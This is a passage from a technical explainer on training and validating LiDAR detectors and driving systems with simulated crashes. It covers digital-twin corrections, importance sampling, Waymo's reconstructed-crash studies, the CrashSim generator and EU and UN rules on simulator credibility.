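Chen and Kuo used a standard detector, CenterPoint, and trained it on a laptop. Most of their improvement came from comparing the twin with real scans of the junction and removing the differences:

| | Twin | Real frames | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | None | Present | Built walking figures from simple shapes, with as many points as real people have |
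| Points per frame | About 220,000 | 50,000 | Deleted points at random |
| Extent of a car's points | 3.4 × 1.4 m, top at 1.2 m | 4.0 × 1.8 m, top at 1.5 m | Enlarged cars to the real median size |
| Points on a nearby car | 213 | 406 | Kept more of the points on objects when thinning the scan |
| Position of the junction | Off by 1.25 m in one direction and 0.25 m in the other | | Shifted the coordinates |

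The size of the cars matters because a detection counts as correct only if its IoU with the real car's box reaches 0.5. A detector that learned the twin's dimensions would draw a box of 5.7 cubic metres for a real car whose box is 10.8 cubic metres. Even if the smaller box lay entirely inside the larger one, the IoU would be 0.53, so almost any error in position would make the detection wrong. Correcting the size and density of the training objects raised AP for cars from about 0.56 to 0.63 on real validation frames.

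Shahbaz and Agarwal left pedestrians out of the twins because CARLA's human models did not match the real data well enough. That is a bad sign for accident data, since a person lying on the road is harder to simulate than one walking. Luo and colleagues found that the "pedestrians" in the Los Angeles twin were 1.84 metres long, against 0.74 metres for real ones. They were probably cyclists, because a bicycle is about that long and the Los Angeles rules count riders as pedestrians. The mismatch alone limited the IoU of a perfectly aligned box to 0.35. Resizing the simulated pedestrians and removing some of their points raised the AP for pedestrians from zero to 0.142 on a small set of real frames.

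Kumar and Soni corrected a different error in Los Angeles. The real LiDAR there leans by about 6.5 degrees, while the ground in their synthetic scans was level. At 40 metres, this tilt moves the road surface up or down by about 4.5 metres, so cars would appear to be in the air or below the ground to a detector trained on the synthetic scans. Levelling each real scan before detection raised mAP on their development frames from 15.8 to 37.2 (out of 100), the largest gain of any step they measured. They also found that their synthetic trucks were about 8.5 metres long, while vehicles labelled as trucks in the real data were closer to six.

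Some of the other gains came from the way the contest scores detections. Average precision (AP) is calculated separately for each class, and wrong boxes with low confidence barely lower it. Chen and Kuo therefore added a copy of every van box to the list of cars, with lower confidence, which raised AP for cars by 0.034 on the test frames. Kumar and Soni gave each pedestrian several boxes of slightly different sizes, hoping one would pass the IoU threshold. These tricks are within the rules, but a car's planning software could not use four boxes for one pedestrian, so the scores somewhat overstate how useful the detectors would be on the road.

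The teams that trained only on synthetic scans also had real data to work with. The rules allowed them to use other public frames from the same junctions to choose between models, measure the size of objects and calibrate the synthetic scans. Every correction in the table depended on such measurements. There is no public collection of scans from which to calculate the same figures for crashed vehicles, such as the median size of a car crushed from the side or the number of points that a LiDAR records on an overturned van at 30 metres.

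### What detectors trained on real scans score at the same junctions

The entrants could not train on real labels, so their results don't directly compare simulated with real training data. Shahbaz and Agarwal had made that comparison earlier, for cars only. At Hannover, they trained two copies of the same detector, one on 6,496 real frames and the other on 8,000 frames from the twin, and tested both on 1,624 other real frames. The copy trained on real frames had an AP of 42.7, and the copy trained on the twin had 44.7. In Los Angeles, their detector trained on 8,000 twin frames reached 63.2, while published scores for detectors of other designs trained on that site's real data ranged from 35.6 to 67.3.

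The evidence that such synthetic data can replace real data from the same place is promising but thin. Kumar and Soni estimated that random variation between training runs changed their own mAP by about three points, which is more than the two-point lead at Hannover. The detector trained on real scans also scored only 42.7, while Upganlawar's detector, trained only on synthetic scans, scored 64.3 for cars at the same junction. Upganlawar's test frames were different and had fewer points, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a carefully tuned detector trained on real scans may be able to do much better than 42.7. A fair comparison would give the real-trained detector the same months of adjustment that the contest entries received, and would include pedestrians.

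Training on a simulated copy of the place where the LiDAR will be used seems to be important. In *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception* (2025), Shahbaz and Agarwal cite an earlier experiment in which detectors trained on ordinary CARLA scenes lost 68% of their mAP when tested on KITTI. Building such a copy is worthwhile for a roadside LiDAR, which scans one junction for years, but less practical for a car, which passes through hundreds of places in a day.

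A fixed sensor also has the advantage of seeing the same background continuously, while a moving car sees it for only a few seconds. Chen and Kuo used this to lower the confidence of detections that appeared at the same position in most frames, because these were usually poles or bushes. This raised their AP for people by 0.041.

### Checking a detector without crash recordings

None of these experiments tested a LiDAR detector on real scans of a crash. Cao and Ramezani, who tried their CARLA scenes on the Uber video, wrote that it would be hard to judge the benefit of simulated accidents because no public dataset of real ones existed. They suggested dashcam footage as a substitute, but it can test only detectors that work on images.

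Developers need simulated accident scans because they lack real ones to train on, and without real scans they also cannot test whether training on simulated ones prepares a model for real accidents.

Testing on more simulated crashes does not show whether a network will work on real ones. Upganlawar built two small networks to refine the position of boxes. They removed 75% to 88% of the error on synthetic data, but the gain on real scans was 0.0015, or practically nothing. A second experiment by Yue and colleagues has a similar limitation. They placed a car at 150 positions in each of 15 game scenes, found the positions where a network trained on KITTI failed, and retrained it on some of the scans. They tested it on the remaining game scans, so the experiment shows only that the network learned to recognize the game's cars in those positions.

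A few real crashes would not be enough either. Suppose a researcher has LiDAR scans of seven wrecks, about as many crashes as the Munich recordings contain, and compares a detector trained with simulated wrecks against one trained without them. Only wrecks that one detector finds and the other misses help to tell them apart. If the detectors were equally good, each of these wrecks would be equally likely to favour either one. Five would all favour the same detector about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. By the usual standard of 5%, training on simulated wrecks would have to improve the result on at least six of the seven and worsen it on none.

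Most real improvements are smaller. If the new detector alone found 15% of the wrecks and the old one alone found 5%, a researcher would need about 150 different wrecks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More sweeps of the same wreck can't substitute for different wrecks. In Kumar and Soni's development frames, a single parked truck appeared repeatedly and inflated the score for trucks so much that they could not tell which changes to the truck detector were real improvements.

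The contest also shows that a developer can be misled even with hundreds of real frames. Chen and Kuo changed the length of truck boxes, which raised AP for trucks by 0.096 on their validation frames but lowered the score on the test frames by 0.021. Corrections of clear differences between the twin and the junction were more dependable, and typically kept between a quarter and three-quarters of their gain on the test frames. A developer working with simulated wrecks would have no such validation or test frames, and so could not tell whether a change helped or hurt.

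Carmakers and robotaxi companies could run the check themselves. Waymo's 79 airbag crashes would be enough to detect a large improvement but not a modest one, and the company could publish the scores without releasing any scans. Researchers without access to such recordings could scan 150 damaged cars in salvage yards with an ordinary automotive LiDAR, from several distances and at the height of a car's roof. This would capture real bent metal, broken glass and missing doors without anyone having to crash a car.

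A test on scans of cars in a salvage yard would cover the shapes of wrecks but not the debris, smoke and injured people around them at a crash scene. It also couldn't check a model that predicts collisions, because the cars are stationary.

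## Testing a driving system on simulated crashes

After a self-driving car detects a wreck, its planning software still has to choose a path in time, and its brakes have to stop the car on that road surface. Developers therefore want to know how often the complete system would crash, and the obvious way to find out is to drive it and count the crashes.

### Why road miles are a slow proof

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of having no deaths over that distance is e^(−rn). That probability is 5% when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would have had at least one death more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

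*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applies this to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

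Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no worse than the average driver, and only if nobody died. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which human drivers would reach in about 8.8 billion miles. Injury rates are easier to measure because injuries are more common. RAND counts 78 injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.8 million miles without one.

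Waymo drives enough miles to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet with no such crashes would need 14 million miles to show a lower rate, and Waymo drives that in less than four weeks. Waymo has had three such crashes, so the 3 in 3/n becomes 7.75, and the upper bound on its rate over 271.3 million miles is 0.029 per million, a seventh of the human rate. But this evidence came only after the public had shared the road with the cars, and it covers a mixture of software versions, some long retired. A newcomer with a hundred test cars can't get such evidence.

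### Importance sampling

Simulated miles cost little, but crashes are as rare in a simulator that copies ordinary traffic as they are on the road. Suppose speeds, gaps, the moment when a pedestrian steps out and everything else that varies between runs occur in the same combinations, and as often, as in real traffic. If the chance of a crash in each run is P, the share of N runs that end in a crash estimates P with a relative error of about 1/√(NP). When P is one in a million, an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, and so 100 million runs. At 20 seconds per run in real time, these would take one machine about 63 years.

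Importance sampling avoids most of this work. The tester draws situations from a different distribution q(x), in which dangerous ones are common, and multiplies each result by the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the likelihood ratio. The estimated crash chance is the sum of the weights of all the runs that crashed, divided by N. A situation that comes up a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth each time, so on average the answer is the same as with plain sampling.

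If crashes occur in a tenth of the runs under q and all have the same weight, that weight must be 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000. In 900 runs there will be about 90 crashes, which give an estimated crash probability of 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), or 10%, and the simulation takes five hours instead of 63 years.

Real weights are never equal, and a poor choice of q can spoil the estimate without warning. If a fifth of the true risk comes from people lying in the road, and q produces this situation once in ten million runs, nearly every batch of 900 runs will miss it. The estimate will then be about 0.8 per million, with a computed error that still looks like roughly 10%. In the rare batch that contains one such situation, its weight is 2 and the estimate jumps to more than 2,000 per million. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*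 addresses this by finding the most likely situation in each cluster of dangerous ones and sampling around all of them. This protects against clusters the tester neglected to sample, but not against those the tester never thought of.

### Where the probabilities come from

The estimate also depends on the accuracy of p(x). Suppose the simulation estimates one crash per million runs, with 0.6 caused by pedestrians stepping out from behind vans and 0.4 by cars running red lights. If pedestrians really step out twice as often as the tester assumed, the true figure is 1.6 crashes per million runs, and the estimate is 38% too low. Running the simulation a million more times would reduce the 10% random error but not this one.

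The tester has to take p(x) from exposure data, which record how often road users get into each situation, whether or not anyone crashes. If the records contain 25 examples of a situation, its frequency is uncertain by about 20%. If they contain none, the 3/n rule applies again. A million recorded miles with no cases are compatible with a rate of up to three cases per million miles. If every case ended in an injury crash, that rate would nearly equal the 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark.

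Simulation still requires road miles, but it makes each one more useful, because dangerous situations are far more common than crashes and ordinary cars with human drivers can record them. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) describes NeuralNDE, a traffic model trained on a real roundabout where police had recorded crashes from 2016 to 2020. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres and the real ones 1.21 times. The mix of crash types and severities was also close. However, the model covers only one roundabout, and most roads have neither the sensors nor enough crashes to check a model this way.

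### Feng's accelerated tests

In a traffic test, many drivers each make many small decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all those decisions. If ten cars make ten decisions each, changing every probability by 10% could give some runs a weight of nearly 14,000 and others a weight of 0.00003, so a few runs would dominate the estimate.

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), background cars drive naturally nearly all the time, and a trained model picks the few moments when one of them does something dangerous. If a driver would naturally cut in with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the model raises this to 1 in 10, a run with that cut-in has a weight of 0.001. Decisions the model leaves unchanged don't affect the weight.

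Training such a model, like testing, is hard because most driving is uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore deleted the uneventful stretches and trained only on the critical moments. Their tests needed 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer miles than tests in natural traffic would. Reduced by the same factors, RAND's 275 million miles would become 2,750 to 275,000.

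The team then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a motorway track and an urban track. Michigan Engineering (2023) shows the car at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The traffic around the car existed only in software, so its LiDAR could not detect the other vehicles and the simulation had to supply them. The results therefore concern planning, steering and braking. This kind of test will not find a weakness like that of Cruise's system, which lost track of a pedestrian in San Francisco.

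### Replays of real fatal crashes

Waymo tested its driving software on simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected the fatal crashes between human drivers and other road users in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo then ran its taxis. They covered 2008 to 2017 and excluded crashes that Waymo's cars could not have encountered, such as those outside its operating conditions. This left 72 crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo study* (2021). The team reconstructed each one and replaced a human driver with the Waymo software.

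Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or mitigated every simulated crash, including all 20 with a pedestrian or a cyclist, except those in which another vehicle struck its vehicle from behind. Mitigated crashes still happened but did less harm, so this result does not show how many crashes the software prevented.

Some of these successes are easy, because any software that obeys the law will avoid a crash when it replaces a driver who caused it by speeding or running a red light. Putting the software in the other car is more informative. Waymo later examined 16 conflicts of that kind from the same set, in which someone else did something sudden. The software prevented 12 of the crashes, and a model of a sober human driver who never looks away prevented 10. The result is respectable because the model is a demanding benchmark, but the difference is only two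 crashes.

The cars in the original crashes had no LiDAR, so there were no scans to replay. The simulation relied on reconstructions, which give the paths of the people and vehicles but not the LiDAR returns they would have produced. The study therefore tests how the software responds once a crossing pedestrian has been detected, but it can't show that a real sensor would have detected the pedestrian in time.

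Waymo has a second kind of replay which, unlike the first, starts from real scans. It simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the software. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers give the software the car's position and speed just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data, and simulate what it would have done. They then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users.

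If the simulated car brakes when the real one did not, the recorded car behind drives through it, because its driver had no reason to slow down. Waymo then has to simulate that driver too, using a model of human reactions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes such models as an active area of research. The replay therefore starts with real LiDAR data but depends more on modelling the longer it runs.

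*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that Waymo also runs its software through a fixed collection of conflicts before launching in a new area, with more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. The software has to do well compared with a model of a human driver, but that comparison can be hard to interpret. One new release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions overall than the previous one. But because it slowed down instead of passing, the human model also began its evasive manoeuvres at a different time, and the software and the human model both collided in only one more scenario. The release still met the criteria, so Waymo made no changes.

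### CrashSim and nuCrash

The Chandler crashes are real but few, so researchers usually generate more by having a program steer another simulated car into the one under test. These crashes tend to look deliberate, because the attacking cars in earlier generators often accelerate until impact, whereas real drivers notice the danger at some point and brake.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, tried to make the other driver more human. Their program, CrashSim, turns an ordinary nuScenes recording into a crash in four steps:

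1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at a map-like picture of the scene and a written description of it, and picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly cause a conflict.
2. The program searches a library of crashes and near-crashes, reconstructed from a large US study of everyday driving, for one that resembles this situation.
3. It transfers the other driver's movements from that crash into the scene, along with the moments at which the driver noticed the danger and reacted to it.
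4. A diffusion model, which produces paths by gradually removing noise from random ones, generates movements for all the surrounding vehicles, with the transferred movements as a guide.

Emergency reactions such as hard braking took up 32% of the sequence before impact in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when CrashSim ran without the library. The library therefore makes the simulated drivers much more realistic, though they still react too slowly. The mix of crash types is also fairly realistic. About 9% of the simulated crashes would have to change category to match US crash statistics, compared with 28% without the vision-language model. Lane-change crashes remain too common because nuScenes has many cars driving side by side.

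Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners through it. The planners performed almost equally on ordinary nuScenes scenes, where the normalized gap between the best and the worst was 0.08, but the gap widened to 0.58 on nuCrash. A planner trained to imitate human drivers reacted late or not at all, especially when the car in front braked, while a rule-based one swerved so violently that it became unstable.

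Each planner in this test receives the map and the exact position, heading and speed of every vehicle, rather than LiDAR data. It makes a new plan every half second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Because the planners had perfect information about the vehicles around them, perception errors cannot explain why some did badly.

CrashSim aims the dangerous car at the path that the nuScenes car originally drove, so a planner that drives more slowly may avoid the crash because it has not arrived yet. Peng and colleagues leave making the surrounding traffic more reactive to future work. nuCrash also doesn't assign weights of the p(x)/q(x) kind. Its mix of crash types resembles the real one, but nuCrash doesn't specify how many miles of driving its 4,000 scenarios represent, so it can rank planners by how they handle danger but can't estimate how often any of them would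 crash.

### Simulation against the test track

A developer can check a simulator by running the same scenario twice, once in software and once with a real car on a closed track, and comparing the verdicts. The rate of agreement is easy to misread. Here is an invented example with 100 scenarios:

| | No collision on the track | Collision on the track |
|---|---|---|
| No collision in simulation | 88 | 5 |
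| Collision in simulation | 3 | 4 |

The simulated and real outcomes agree in 92 of the 100 cases, but the simulator missed five of the nine real collisions. Predicting no collision every time would have been right in 91 cases.

The rate also depends on which scenarios the tester picks. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in 13.8 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared in simulation, but needs 16.1 metres if it reaches only 6 on the real, slightly damp track. With a pedestrian dummy 20 metres ahead, both cars stop in time and the results agree. At 15 metres, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits the dummy at 13 km/h. The simulator makes the same error in both tests, so it is better to compare measurements such as the moment of braking, the closest distance and the speed at impact, which expose the error even when there is no collision.

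Agreement between simulation and track tests also provides little evidence about perception when the other road users are virtual, as in the Autoware trials. Even in ordinary traffic, LiDARsim mispredicted whether a detector would find a vehicle in 13.5% of cases. In a conflict where the outcome depends on detecting one vehicle early, such an error could reverse the test result.

Track tests with physical objects do involve the LiDAR, but a track is a poor place to check the part of a simulation that comes after the first impact. Testers use soft dummies and foam cars so that a failure doesn't hurt anyone or wreck the test car. These can stand in the way, cross the road or brake hard, but they do not crumple like a car or fly off a bonnet like a person.

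### What regulators accept

The European Union has the most detailed rules in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driverless vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or as automated valet parking. A manufacturer may submit simulations, track tests and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests. For collision avoidance, these include a stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, and objects such as a dustbin or a fallen scooter. The required tests don't include an overturned car or a person lying on the road, though the authority can ask for extra scenarios.

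A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that the simulator is credible. The regulation names five properties for the authority to judge: what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. For a LiDAR simulation the work would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer states what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where it stops being valid.
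2. It documents the real data used for calibration and keeps every version of the software that produced evidence.
3. It checks the code for errors and varies the inputs, such as the share of lost echoes, to find out which ones affect the result most.
4. It compares simulation with reality on measures such as detection rate, time to collision and the start of braking. It can do this for the LiDAR model alone or for the whole vehicle.
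5. It works out how uncertain the results are and adds a safety margin.

If simulated distances can be off by half a metre, a run in which the car misses a pedestrian by 40 centimetres should not count as a pass.

This procedure is sensible but has two weaknesses. The manufacturer chooses the measures and justifies how large a difference is tolerable, and the authority reviews the paperwork but does not have to run physical tests of the simulator. A harder problem is getting real data to compare with the simulation. A manufacturer can quickly validate its LiDAR model on ordinary traffic, but validating it on crashed vehicles would require scans that hardly anyone outside the industry has.

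The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. It removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for valet parking at up to 30 km/h, but the limit still applies to robotaxis. It did not change the credibility requirements.

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. It requires an audited safety management system, and UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the duty to keep reporting serious events after launch. The meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs'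 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) show that the rules rely more on these than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Shortly before the vote, a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator they use.

Simulation is also spreading to the approval of ordinary vehicles. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems already have an annex on simulator credibility (EUR-Lex). At a May 2026 workshop, most participants wanted to base virtual testing for other vehicle regulations on the new text for automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026).

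In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them, so a driverless system can reach the road without any federal official having accepted or rejected a simulated test. The UN drafted a parallel global technical regulation that countries where carmakers self-certify can use. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it too avoids explicit performance limits and asks for credible evidence from the track, the road and simulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft in January 2026. A UN vote does not make the regulation American law, because each country that signed the underlying agreement starts its own adoption process and can decline by written notice.

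### Arguments over simulated tests

Simulation lets testers run two software versions through the same 10,000 conflicts, so that any difference between the results comes from the software rather than luck. Nobody gets hurt when the simulated car fails, so testers can run tests with pedestrians at speeds that no track operator would permit. They can also change one condition and keep the rest the same, to learn whether the car would still have stopped if the road had been wet or the pedestrian had started half a second later. With a generator such as the Waymo World Model, they may be able to describe the change in words.

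Scripted tests cover only the crashes that somebody has thought of, which is the usual objection to testing in simulation. Cruise's software did not allow for the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, and a list of test scenarios written by the same engineers might well have omitted it too. Developers can add thousands of variations of such a crash afterwards, but by then someone has been injured. It is better to let simulated road users make mistakes with one another, as the drivers in NeuralNDE do, because this produces secondary crashes that nobody scripted. Such crashes matter especially for robotaxis, since 19 of Waymo's 79 airbag crashes followed an earlier collision. Even so, the model generates only the kinds of mistake that it has learned or that its designers have allowed.

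Errors that the simulator shares with the driving software are harder to notice. If a company develops both its detector and its LiDAR simulator on recordings of ordinary traffic, the data for both lacks the torn metal and missing echoes of a wreck. A simulated van on its side may then be easier to detect than a real one, so the simulated car will brake in time, and repeating the test a hundred million times won't reveal the error. A second simulator from a different team helps, because where the two disagree, at least one is wrong. But if both were built from the same kind of traffic, they can make the same mistakes about wrecks, which only a comparison with real scans of damaged vehicles can reveal.

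Waymo had a conflict of interest in its Chandler study, because it chose the crashes, reconstructed them, ran its own software on them and reported the outcome. The selection rules are public and the company counted every fatal crash that met them, which limits cherry-picking, but no outsider can rerun the test. Academic studies avoid the conflict of interest, but they test software that no robotaxi company uses. Outsiders could instead write the scenarios and keep them secret until the day of the test, much as the organizers of the UrbanTwin contest hid their labels.

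Waymo could also check its simulator against real crash rates. It already uses simulated deployments to estimate a collision rate, which it compares with human benchmarks before deciding whether to launch. About 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles are enough to estimate the real rate to within roughly 15%. If Waymo published its forecast before entering each new city, anyone could compare it with the federal crash reports a year or two later, and the company would not have to release any LiDAR scans.
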